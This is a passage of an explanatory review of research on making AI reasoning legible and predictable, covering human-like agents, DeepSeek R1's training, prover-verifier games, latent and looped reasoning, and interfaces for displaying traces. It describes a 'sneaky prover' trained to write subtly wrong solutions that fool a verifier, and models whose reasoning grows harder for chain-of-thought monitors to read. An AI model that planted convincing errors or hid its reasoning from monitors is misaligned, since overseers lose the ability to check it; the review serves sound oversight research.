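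These results fit the idea of explicability, since people seem to dislike moves that make no sense to them. But they don't show that people prefer a human-like partner. Siu and colleagues couldn't test the agents that imitate people, because the developers hadn't released them. An agent can also avoid moves that confuse people without playing as a person would.

Most chess engines look for the strongest move, but Maia, released in 2020, was trained to predict the move that a human player of a given rating would make. It predicts amateurs' moves better than much stronger engines do. Some of Maia's developers later trained "skill-compatible" engines to share one side of a game with a weaker partner. In one version, chance decided which of the two made each move. The skill-compatible engines did better in this role than a conventional engine that would normally beat them, partly because they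 avoided positions their partner couldn't handle. But the partner was a version of Maia, so the experiments didn't measure whether people would prefer to play with these engines.

### Training on human choices

A single language model can also learn to imitate people in many settings. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a version of the language model Llama trained on over ten million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than nearly all the specialised models psychologists had built for those experiments.

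Critics doubt that this makes Centaur a model of how people think, since it could have learned patterns in the data that don't carry over to anything else. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) tested it on a new game in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. The game has four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. One shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, then has to say which one is different. Some buttons are unavailable in some rounds.

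People identified the right button in about 61% of games, and the best possible strategy would do so in 68%. Centaur did little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and no better than comparable Llama models. Its play was also far from people's, and suggested that it lost earlier evidence and made little use of what it retained. Its developers built it to predict people's choices rather than to win games, but a model that chose as people do would win this game most of the time. So Centaur may resemble people only in situations similar to its training data.

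### Reasoning that sounds human

In the same experiment, Guiomar and colleagues tested eight models with and without reasoning at length before answering. With this reasoning, the best of them won about as often as people. They also became more like people in several ways, such as weighing early and late evidence more evenly and repeating their last choice less often.

But they won in different ways. The researchers calculated how much each player lost by pressing uninformative buttons and how much by drawing the wrong conclusion from what they saw. People lost 1.5 percentage points through their choice of buttons and 5.8 through their conclusions. Models with extended reasoning lost 5.1 points through their choice of buttons and 2.9 through their conclusions. Anyone who expected such a model to play as they do would double-check its conclusion and trust it to collect the evidence, when they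 should do the opposite.

Even where the models became more human-like, this may only reflect that they became better players. An ideal player weighs all the evidence evenly, and people come fairly close to this, so a model that improves for any reason will tend to look more like a person, at least until it becomes better than people.

Reasoning text can also sound more orderly than human thought. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with ten students, using 630 think-aloud remarks the students made while solving chemistry problems. The researchers gave the model the previous remark and asked it to continue as a novice student would. Sometimes they also gave it the problem, the student's earlier answers and the tutoring software's feedback.

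The model's versions were much longer than the students' and followed much more closely from whatever came before. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model offered to explain everything step by step, then reconstructed the whole problem. The model's continuations scored 0.16 for similarity in meaning to what the students really said, on a measure where identical remarks would score 1. Extra information raised the score to 0.19 but made the fluency of the model's text even less like a student's.

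Borchers and colleagues also asked the model how likely the student was to get the next step right. The students were right about 36% of the time, but the model's average estimate was 69%, and 83% when it had the extra information. It overestimated much less when it only had to answer yes or no, but it was still barely better than chance at telling which steps a student would get right. GPT-4.1 is now an old model and isn't a reasoning model, and the researchers deliberately kept their instructions short, so a newer model with more detailed instructions might do better. Still, a teacher who relied on these imitations would get a misleading idea of how students think and how much help they need.

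### Whether a human-like system is easier to predict

None of these experiments directly tested the main assumption by asking people to predict the behavior of a more human-like and a less human-like version of the same system. Studies of *Overcooked* partners come closest. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) both asked players to rate an agent's consistency and human-likeness separately. This separation makes sense because an agent that always carries onions by the longer route is predictable but unlike a person, and human players can be less predictable because they change their minds.

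People can also learn what a system is about to do when it doesn't think or act like a person. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), a second program predicted the agent's next few moves and drew them on the kitchen floor as arrows.

Making an AI system more like a person should help users most when its mistakes also resemble a person's. Vafa and colleagues found that people use a few answers to predict what else a system can do, and that they do so in fairly regular ways. Those predictions would be right more often if a model's abilities varied from question to question as a person's do. It is much less clear that human-like representations would have this effect, and human-sounding text might have none. An assistant can write "wait, let me check that" and still fail a question that anyone who had just answered the previous one would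 get right.

Human-like mistakes also have a drawback, because people may not notice an error they would have made themselves. Suppose an AI system adds up a restaurant bill and forgets the service charge, as its user often does. The user would predict the total correctly and see nothing wrong. A stranger mistake, such as a total in the millions, would be harder to predict but much easier to notice. Training a system to make human errors could therefore improve people's scores on forward simulation while making the system less useful for checking their work.

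### What imitation may cost

One objection to human-like training is that it limits what a system can do. AlphaGo defeated one of the world's best Go players with the help of a move that he said no human would have made. Sucholutsky and Griffiths point out that in fields such as protein folding and drug design, human ways of seeing the problem may not help, and a model should be aligned with the laws of physics instead. The *Overcooked* model that imitated people was also a weaker partner than the agent trained to work with it.

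But this objection applies mainly to copying what people do. When Muttenthaler and colleagues changed how their models grouped images, the models became more accurate on tasks that people are good at. *Concept Alignment* similarly argues that unexpected solutions are welcome when the aim is discovery, but that a self-driving car that makes mistakes no human driver would make is dangerous to everyone who has to anticipate its behavior.

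Human data also contains human errors. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that a model aligned with people may reproduce or even amplify their social biases. Muttenthaler and colleagues say perfect alignment may be undesirable because human judgment is full of flaws and contradictions. They suggest learning from human knowledge without its imperfections, but someone must then decide what counts as an imperfection. Both pairs of experiments averaged over many people, which removes individual errors but not the mistakes most people share.

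The most important objection for mental models is that giving a system some human traits encourages people to assume it has others. Saßmannshausen and Wagener already see experience with human colleagues as a source of wrong expectations about language models, and Rane and colleagues give a reason why conversation may not correct these expectations. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and everything the linguist observes would fit either meaning. Someone chatting with a language model is in a similar position, because the model can use a word correctly in every sentence they see and still apply it differently in the next case.

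People can usually assume that they mean much the same thing as each other because they have similar bodies and experiences. AI systems don't share these, so Rane and colleagues think they should have to meet a higher standard of proof. The researchers still want to make AI systems really resemble people, by training them to connect words to images and other experience and by building systems that adjust their meaning in conversation as people do. They hope that talking to an AI system will eventually work as well as talking to a person.

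That would answer the objection if the resemblance were complete, but developers can make a system sound human long before they can make it think or fail like a person. Users mostly see the wording, which is an unreliable guide to how the system reasons and when it will fail. A student who claims to be "a bit confused" about a chemistry problem probably needs help, but a model that says the same may be no more likely to get the problem wrong than when it sounds sure.

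## Training language models to write reasoning that people can follow

A system can write reasoning that people can follow without thinking like a person, just as a set of accounts can be easy to check however the bookkeeper did the sums. A developer could therefore train a model to write clearly without changing how it works out its answers. In practice, developers have mostly trained reasoning models to get the right answer, and have found that this does not automatically make the models write clearly.

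### What a reward for right answers leaves out

Developers usually train language models to reason with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. An attempt normally counts as successful if its final answer is correct, because software can check that easily. This training doesn't score the reasoning before the answer, so it reinforces muddled reasoning that reaches the right answer as much as clear reasoning that does.

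The Chinese company DeepSeek saw the effect when it trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the researchers gave R1-Zero no examples of written-out reasoning to start from, because they suspected that human patterns would keep it from finding better ones. R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each question. A response earned a reward r for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. The training then strengthened or weakened each response according to its advantage, A:

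A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If four of the 16 responses are right and all the markers are in place, each right response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The advantage applies to the whole response, including any odd phrasing or change of language.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew much longer, and it began to write "wait" and go back over earlier steps. The traces were also hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese, the main languages in the underlying model's training text.

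For R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It also added a language-consistency reward:

R = (words in the target language) / (all words in the trace)

DeepSeek rewarded its model for the share of words in a reasoning trace that were in the intended language, and added this to the reward for the answer. A 200-word trace that should be in English but contains 30 Chinese words earns 0.85. DeepSeek also trained a smaller model with and without the language reward. The traces stayed in one language with the reward but mixed languages steadily more without it. The model did about as well at mathematics either way, but slightly worse at coding with the language reward.

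The full-size R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a little more than R1-Zero, so the rest of its training more than made up for any loss there. But a trace can be entirely in English and still be impossible to follow. DeepSeek applied its helpfulness reward only to the summary that R1 writes after its reasoning, to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible.

### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried to train models to write legible solutions. They began with a model from the GPT-4 family and rewarded it only for correct answers to grade-school word problems. The model began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. The researchers gave human contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct.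 The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained versions of the model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

Asking people to rate every solution during training would be slow and expensive, so the researchers used a much smaller language model as a stand-in for the human reader. They adapted a game that other researchers had proposed in 2021. The larger model is the prover, which writes solutions, and the smaller one is the verifier, which scores them. Each round goes as follows:

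1. The prover writes many solutions to one half of the problems. The verifier learns from these to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones.
2. The prover then trains on the other half, with instructions that assign it one of two roles. As the helpful prover, it earns more for a correct solution the higher the verifier scores it. As the sneaky prover, it earns more for an incorrect solution the higher the verifier scores it. In either role, a solution with a below-average score earns a penalty.
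3. The researchers add the new solutions, including the ones that fooled the verifier, to the data for training the verifier in the next round.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover calculated 5 × 9 as 36. By the third round, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. This arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to check the question to notice that Shawna's age is wrong.

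These planted mistakes force the verifier to check solutions properly, which changes what the helpful prover has to write. When the researchers dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for a high score, it eventually learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. A pilot study with some design flaws found no significant improvement in how well people judged the prover's solutions.

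With both roles in place, the helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those the model had written before any of this training, when it mostly imitated human derivations. But its accuracy had risen only about half as much as that of the model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the two accuracies at 60% and 80%, a difference of 20 percentage points that is called the legibility tax.

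The game worked when the verifier was trained with between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power. At 1/10,000, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped improving from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. Training against a verifier that can fill in any gap does little to discourage the prover from leaving gaps.

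The models in this work are now several generations old, the problems are easy for current models, and the researchers tested only one set of problems, all with known answers. Still, the work provides the most direct evidence so far that training can make a model's reasoning easier for people to check, because the researchers had people check it.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

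Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the legibility tax, because a single text in their game had to both lead the prover to the answer and convince the verifier. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training another to turn the result into a readable justification.

Kim and Lee tried this with small, older models. They trained a solver for correctness alone, which got 57.0% of a set of grade-school problems right. They then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's work so that a weaker verifier could check it. The translator had to keep the solver's answer even when it was wrong, but it received a negative reward for a convincing proof of a wrong answer. The translator got 56.9% of the problems right, so making the work easier to check lost almost no accuracy. A model trained with the ordinary game got only 22.3% right.

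That last figure probably exaggerates the benefit of separation. Kim and Lee note that the ordinary prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its poor result. They observed that the proofs became shorter and better structured, but didn't test them on people.

A translation produced separately from the solver's work may not give users an accurate mental model of the solver. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the solver's work, which is a much weaker condition than reflecting how the solver got there. Because the translation is a post-hoc explanation, it may help users notice a wrong answer but may not help them predict what the solver will do next. Kirchner and colleagues accept the same limitation in their own method, since they define a legible solution as one that people can check, however the model arrived at it.

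### The traces that teach best

Developers also train small models on the reasoning traces of larger ones. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared how well small models learn from different kinds of traces with how easy people find those traces to read. They trained four small models on questions about which events happened at the same time, using four kinds of text: R1's traces, summaries of those traces, post-hoc explanations based on them, and short traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts to guarantee they were correct.

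R1's traces gave the best accuracy in three of the four models. The program's traces gave some of the worst, as did traces that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Readers had nearly the opposite preference. On a five-point scale, they rated their understanding at 3.46 for R1's traces and 4.56 for the program's. They rated mental demand at 4.65 for R1's and 2.31 for the program's. The summaries scored 4.55 for understanding and 2.87 for mental demand.

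Only 25 people rated each kind of text. They saw five examples, all from the same task, and reported how well they understood them, but weren't tested on it. The texts differed in length as well as style. R1's traces are long, while the summaries had to be under 100 words, so the small models may have learned more from R1's traces because they contained more worked material. The experiment shows that a developer who picks traces for their effect on accuracy can end up with the ones that people like least, but it doesn't show that being hard to read makes a trace better for training.

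### Whether a weaker model can take over

A long, messy trace may contain every step a reader needs, including some that a shorter one skips. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tests how useful a trace is by giving a weak model the first part of a stronger model's trace and having it finish the problem. Let μ(x) be the share of problems that weak models get right after seeing the first x% of the trace. The stronger model's transfer utility is the average of μ(x) over x = 2, 4, 6, ..., 100. It is high if the trace helps the weak models early on rather than only near the end.

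The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission puzzles. More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, but the correlation was modest (−0.39) and had large exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most accurate at 81% but ranked eleventh for transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek R1 ranked third and fourth for accuracy, both at about 70%, and first and third for transfer utility. The ranking was similar when the researchers cut the traces off just before the right answer first appeared, so the weak models weren't just copying the answer.

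Shorter traces were often less complete. Gemma 3 12B averaged 686 tokens per trace and ranked seventh for transfer utility, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 and ranked second.

R1's traces make it harder to justify using small models as stand-ins for human readers. Participants in Bhambri and colleagues' study found the traces exhausting, but weak models got more help from them than from most other traces. A person has to read thousands of tokens of repetition and false starts to find the useful steps, while a weak model can process them all in seconds. In the prover-verifier game, the small model's judgments did carry over to people, but the solutions were short, and the small model had to reject mistakes as well as benefit from good steps.

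### Training with several listeners

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned a similar test into a training method. A "speaker" model writes a trace, and the researchers cut it off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three different "listener" models each continue the trace from every cutoff. The speaker earns one point each time a listener reaches the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so a trace can earn up to nine points.

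On its own, this reward made the speaker less accurate. The researchers then added a reward for correct answers, but the two rewards interfered and the model learned little. In their final method, the listeners' reward shapes the trace, and a separate round of training corrects the final answer without scoring the trace.

The averages below are for one speaker, Qwen3-14B, on four sets of reasoning problems. Another language model scored the traces' legibility out of 100.

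| Training | Accuracy (%) | Legibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 93.2 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0 | 91.1 |
| Listeners only | 48.1 | 94.7 |
| Both in a single reward | 49.8 | 93.2 |
| Listeners, then correct answers separately | 53.0 | 94.1 |

Training for correct answers lowered legibility by 2.1 points, and training with listeners raised it by 1.5. Sivakumaran and colleagues intended the listeners' reward mainly to make traces more faithful, so the legibility gain was a side effect. The final method kept most of that gain and still produced a model more accurate than the untrained one. It also made the traces somewhat more direct, with fewer reversals such as "hold on".

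These differences are small, every version scored above 90, and a model's clarity ratings may not match a person's. The pattern is more informative than the numbers. As in Kim and Lee's experiment, the loss in accuracy mostly disappeared when correctness and clarity were trained separately.

### Reasoning without text

All these methods work on what a model writes down, but a language model also does a lot of computation before it produces each token. Some models are designed to do more of their reasoning in that computation. A latent reasoning model feeds the output of its last layer straight back in as the next input, without turning it into a word first. This takes less computation than writing out every step, but it leaves no text for people to read.

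Researchers can sometimes recover the steps. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied two designs of this kind, using small models that took six hidden steps before answering. On logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed the hidden steps, so there was little reasoning to recover. On arithmetic problems, the models did need the hidden steps. The researchers converted each one into the ten words or numbers it most resembled and searched these for the expected calculation. For a problem asking how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, they found the numbers 30, 40 and 70 in the right order.

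The researchers found a complete expected calculation for up to 65–93% of the problems a model got right, depending on the model, and less often for those it got wrong. They could also recover working they had not specified in advance for most right answers but only a minority of wrong ones. So hidden reasoning can be quite ordinary, at least when models with about a billion parameters or fewer do simple sums. It was also no more accurate than written reasoning on these problems. A version of Llama that wrote out its steps got 59.4% right, and the two latent versions got 56.0% and 35.7%.

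Looping is a less drastic change. An ordinary language model passes its data through each layer once for every token. A looped model passes the data through the same layers several times before producing each token. *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (新智元, 2026) cites Google research in which a model with k layers, looped L times, came close to an ordinary model with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks. A looped model still writes a trace, but it can do more computation between one word and the next.

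Even models without such designs can do computation that doesn't show in the text they produce. *當思考鏈拒絕被閱讀 AI推理追蹤的審計危機與可控性焦慮* (張, 2026) describes a July 2026 paper in which leading models became up to 13 percentage points more accurate when they could produce meaningless filler tokens before answering.

### How readable the newest traces are

Looping became controversial in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique would make less of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in Astra and other current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

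In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning. According to 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, which translates and summarises his article, he thinks traces are getting shorter because better models make fewer mistakes and so have less to correct. According to the same summary, OpenAI acknowledges in its safety documentation for Astra that the model's traces have become harder to monitor, but no evidence links this to looping.

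OpenAI has since found several causes that can make models harder to monitor through their reasoning traces. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models better at predicting ordinary text can also solve more problems without writing out any reasoning, and that some architectural changes increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what its trace contains. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

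Monitoring differs slightly from legibility. A trace could explain nine steps clearly and omit the tenth, which would mislead a monitor more than a reader who only wants to check the nine. But if a model stops writing a step down because it no longer needs to, neither the monitor nor the reader can check that step.

Outsiders can't check how readable the raw traces of the leading commercial models are, because developers release only summaries. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude and Gemini out of their comparison for this reason. There is some evidence about the models' ordinary prose from a study by Thomas Hikaru Clark, Matias Martin and Kyle Mahowald, described in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026). They found that AI text has become denser and relies more than human writing on grammatical constructions that slow readers down. They blame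 training that favours being correct and efficient over being understood. Raw traces are under the same pressure and almost nobody reads them, so they may well be denser still, but this is a guess.

### Whether legibility and capability have to conflict

A requirement to be readable limits which traces a model can use, and the best trace within a limited set can't be better than the best one overall:

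best accuracy with readable traces ≤ best accuracy with any traces

The two sides are equal if some readable trace works as well as any unreadable one. This must be very nearly true for grade-school mathematics, because textbooks are full of readable, correct solutions. The 20-point loss of accuracy in 2024 therefore came from how the researchers trained the model, and later experiments support this. Kim and Lee nearly removed the loss by having a second model write the proof. Sivakumaran and colleagues improved both accuracy and legibility in a single model by training for them separately, and DeepSeek's language reward reduced performance only slightly.

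There could be a real conflict between accuracy and readability for problems that have no readable solution. Kirchner and colleagues mention recognising a face, which people do easily but can't explain in a way that would convince anyone else. There may be similar cases in science or engineering, where a model reaches a reliable judgment from thousands of weak clues. Nobody could follow a full account of those clues, and a short one would leave most of them out.

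For most other problems, the lasting conflict is probably over cost. Readers need steps that a capable model can skip, and the extra tokens cost money. 張 describes HybridAgent, an October 2026 design that reasons in hidden states and produces text only for its output and for instructions to other software. This reportedly makes the reasoning 2.7 to 3.7 times cheaper. A developer could keep that saving and generate a readable explanation only when a user asks for one, but the explanation would be a post-hoc account of reasoning that was never put into words.

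## How reasoning is displayed: full text, summaries, plans and diagrams

Users see a model's reasoning only in the form a developer chooses to display. The developer can show the whole trace, have another model shorten it, divide it into labelled stages, or show only a few decisions. None of this requires retraining the model, so the display is much easier to change than the reasoning behind it.

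### From the trace to the screen

A reasoning trace can change a lot before users see it. *ReTrace* turns DeepSeek R1's traces into diagrams. Software splits each trace at every line break and numbers the pieces. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then sorts the pieces into phases: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, usually checking and revising it, and giving the final answer. It also divides each phase into smaller parts, such as trying an alternative, and summarizes every phase and part. Users see the phase summaries first and can click through to the parts, then to R1's own words.

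The labels and summaries are one model's interpretation of another's text, and they can mislead. In one example, R1 calculates that a girl needs $5 more for a wallet, then repeats the sum and gets the same result. Gemini labels the repeat "Correction", although R1 made no mistake. Users can click to see that the results match, but those who read only the labels may think the first answer was wrong.

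Some displays leave out most of the trace. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a panel that sits beside an AI agent while it works on a multi-step task, such as building a web app. A small, fast model reads the agent's trace and code as they appear and picks out decisions that the user's instructions left open. If someone asks for a potluck planner, for example, Sidecar may point out the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes. It also suggests additions, such as an allergy warning.

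Sidecar's panel shows no decisions until the agent has produced enough material to base them on, and then shows more the longer the agent runs. It adds nothing new while the user is typing to the agent, and it removes outdated suggestions. The researchers first tried using a model to predict how long each wait would last, but the predictions weren't accurate enough to use.

### What current products show

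OpenAI and Anthropic release only summaries of their models' reasoning, according to their documentation. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, add that OpenAI's system can carry reasoning from one request to the next in encrypted form, so a later answer can build on text that neither the developer nor the user can read. DeepSeek's V4-Flash model returns the reasoning text itself, as do two other Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

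Google's products differ in what they show users during a task. In experiments by Pu and colleagues, Antigravity 2.0, a Google tool for building software with agents, displayed a reasoning trace while the agent worked. The researchers don't specify whether the trace was the raw text or a summary. Google's AI Studio, which they used to generate videos, mostly showed a spinner until the clip was ready.

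Companies have a commercial reason to hide reasoning traces, since competitors can train models on them. Conklin and North cite research on stealing traces from closed models. Even when a model returns its full trace, the company building an app on it can shorten or hide the text before users see it.

### Six ways to set out a solution

Developers who show the reasoning steps can present them in several ways. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compares six formats. One of the paper's prompts contains a simple problem that shows the differences: if Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more, how many do they have together?

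- A direct answer gives 12, with little or no working.
- A step-by-step solution (Zero-shot CoT) works out that Anna has 7 and adds 5.
- A majority solution (CoT-SC) looks similar, but the model solves the problem five times and shows one solution that reached the most common answer, with a score for how many agreed.
- A planned solution (Plan-and-Solve) first states that it will find Anna's apples and then add Elsa's, and then does so.
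- A solution by subquestions (Least-to-Most) asks how many apples Anna has, answers that, and uses the answer in the next question.
- A template solution (Buffer of Thoughts) starts from a general method for problems of this type and fills in the numbers.

The researchers had GPT-5 solve 140 problems in all six formats and kept the 27 it got right every time, so that people would compare formats rather than answers. These were nine problems each in arithmetic, factual questions that combine several sources, and logic. The researchers call the texts reasoning traces, but GPT-5's reasoning is hidden and happens before it responds, so the texts were worked solutions that it wrote on request.

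Fifty people, recruited in university classes, each saw three problems of one type. For the first, they identified the most important steps. For the second, they looked for errors. The researchers had given some of the solutions a single error each, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. For the third, participants rated how much they would rely on the reasoning and how easy it was to understand. They saw all six formats each time, in random order, and chose a favourite at the end.

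| Format | Favourite of (people) | False alarms (%) | Errors located (%) | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 12.5 | 60.0 | 3.66 |
| Step by step | 11 | 7.7 | 95.5 | 4.12 |
| Majority | 0 | 12.5 | 73.2 | 3.61 |
| Planned | 13 | 19.2 | 57.1 | 3.62 |
| Subquestions | 11 | 20.8 | 90.5 | 3.28 |
| Template | 7 | 17.4 | 52.2 | 3.08 |

A false alarm means that someone reported an error in a correct solution. An error counts as located only if someone picked the step that contained it.

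The planned format got the most votes, 26% against 22% for step by step, but that is a difference of two people, so the study gives little reason to think that people prefer plans to plain steps. Although the two formats were about equally popular, people located nearly all the errors in the step-by-step solutions and little more than half of those in the planned ones.

The gap in false alarms is less certain. Each person checked only one solution per format for errors, and some of those solutions were flawed, so few correct ones were left that could produce a false alarm. Five false alarms in 26 correct solutions would give 19.2%, and two would give 7.7%. Lim and colleagues don't report significance tests for these comparisons.

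The formats are also hard to separate from the prompts that produced them. The step-by-step prompt mostly just told GPT-5 to think step by step, while the planned prompt for arithmetic and logic told it to extract the relevant variables, make a plan and take care with its calculations. The solutions could therefore differ in length, wording and detail as well as layout, and a planted error may have been easier to see in some of them. For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the subquestion and template formats, so those two formats were tested on a different mix of problems from the other four. This doesn't affect the comparison between planned and step-by-step solutions, which contained errors on the same problems.

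Splitting a solution into labelled parts did little to help people see its structure. About 60% of participants noticed a change of approach in the planned solutions, where the model moves from planning to solving, compared with 58% in the step-by-step solutions. Participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement was 0.30 for step-by-step solutions, 0.26 for planned ones and 0.11 for templates, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

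People's opinions were more useful when the question was more specific. Sixteen people said errors were easiest to detect in the step-by-step format, the most for any format. Thirteen said errors were easiest to locate with subquestions, which came second in the test. People chose the planned format most often when asked about reliability and confidence in a decision. Lim and colleagues stress that subquestions were popular for checking but caused the most false alarms. However, people also located 90.5% of the errors in that format, so it may just have made them more willing to report errors, real or not.

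### Diagrams of long traces

The solutions in that study averaged about four steps, too few to need a diagram. R1's traces are much longer and keep returning to the same point. *ReTrace* tested whether diagrams help with these by showing 18 people three traces, one as raw text, one as a block diagram and one as a timeline. In the block diagram, each phase of the reasoning is a box that expands when clicked. In the timeline, the phases run from left to right and longer ones take up more space. Each person saw a different problem in each format, and the pairing of problems with formats varied from person to person.

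| Median result or number of people | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of strategy summary (0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of checking (percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Found where R1 became confident (of 18) | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Ease of the task (1–7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Judged the answer's correctness accurately (of 18) | 17 | 17 | 16 |
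| Confidence in that judgment (1–5) | 5 | 5 | 4 |

With either diagram, people wrote somewhat better summaries of how R1 had approached the problem and described more of the ways it checked its work. They improved most at estimating how much of the trace consisted of checking, but the diagrams displayed that figure, so people only had to read it off. This was the only gain in comprehension that the researchers report as statistically significant, and it was significant only for the blocks. The timeline was the worst format for finding the step at which R1 became confident.

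The evidence that diagrams save effort is better. Workload was significantly lower with the blocks than with raw text, and people found the task significantly easier with the timeline. They didn't finish significantly faster, perhaps because clicking through an unfamiliar diagram takes time.

The diagrams did not help people judge whether the answer was right, but there was little room for improvement. The problems were easy (one only required adding 48 and 24), and 17 of 18 people judged correctly from the raw text. The researchers suggest that seeing a model's detours can keep users from trusting it too much, but testing that would require wrong answers that people might plausibly accept. Most participants said they were more confident because they understood the reasoning better, but some said that seeing R1 hesitate and check itself so often gave them doubts. In one trace, 88% of the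 steps were checks and revisions.

### Letting users correct the reasoning

Someone who finds a wrong assumption in a diagram still has to get the model to stop using it. Conklin and North propose a shared workspace in which users could do this directly. It stores each exchange as a card containing the prompt, the response, any available reasoning, a diagram of that reasoning and the user's notes. A user could mark a passage as wrong, comment on it or exclude it from what the model reads next. The conversation would then continue on a new branch, with the old one kept for comparison.

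Words deleted from the screen stay in the model's input until the workspace builds a new input without them and has the model continue from there. The workspace also has to search earlier answers and summaries for the same assumption, since the model may have repeated it. If part of the reasoning is encrypted, the user can't edit it, and the safest option is to start again from text that everyone can read. So far the prototype only lets people view and navigate the reasoning. The editing tools are still a proposal, and there are no results from users yet.

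### Plans and decisions of AI agents

Agents make the display problem harder because they act as well as answer. By the time a user reads about an agent's assumption, the agent may have already written a program or bought a ticket based on it.

Showing a plan in advance gives the user a chance to object. Two systems described in *Atlas* (2026) go further. In Cocoa, researchers and agents write a plan together and take turns carrying it out, and Magentic-UI includes safeguards on the agent's actions. But users can start approving plans out of habit. In interviews for *Waypoint* (2026), one user of coding agents described learning to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" instead of discussing the plan. People often checked whether the agent had understood the request, but not whether its proposal would work. A polished plan could also hide doubtful premises, and the agent could still carry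 out an approved plan badly.

Users can also follow the agent as it works, but the raw trace is a poor way to do this. Pu and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched for mistakes, but most found the traces hard to follow. The researchers then had 16 people do one task with Sidecar and one without. Half made videos and half built web apps.

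With Sidecar, people spent 13% of the waiting time on other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it. On a seven-point scale, their median rating for involvement in what the agent was doing rose from 3.5 to 5, and their rating for considering alternatives they wouldn't have thought of rose from 4 to 6. Six people noticed an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game it was building and stepped in. In the other task, without Sidecar, the same person didn't really understand what the agent was doing until they saw the interface it had built.

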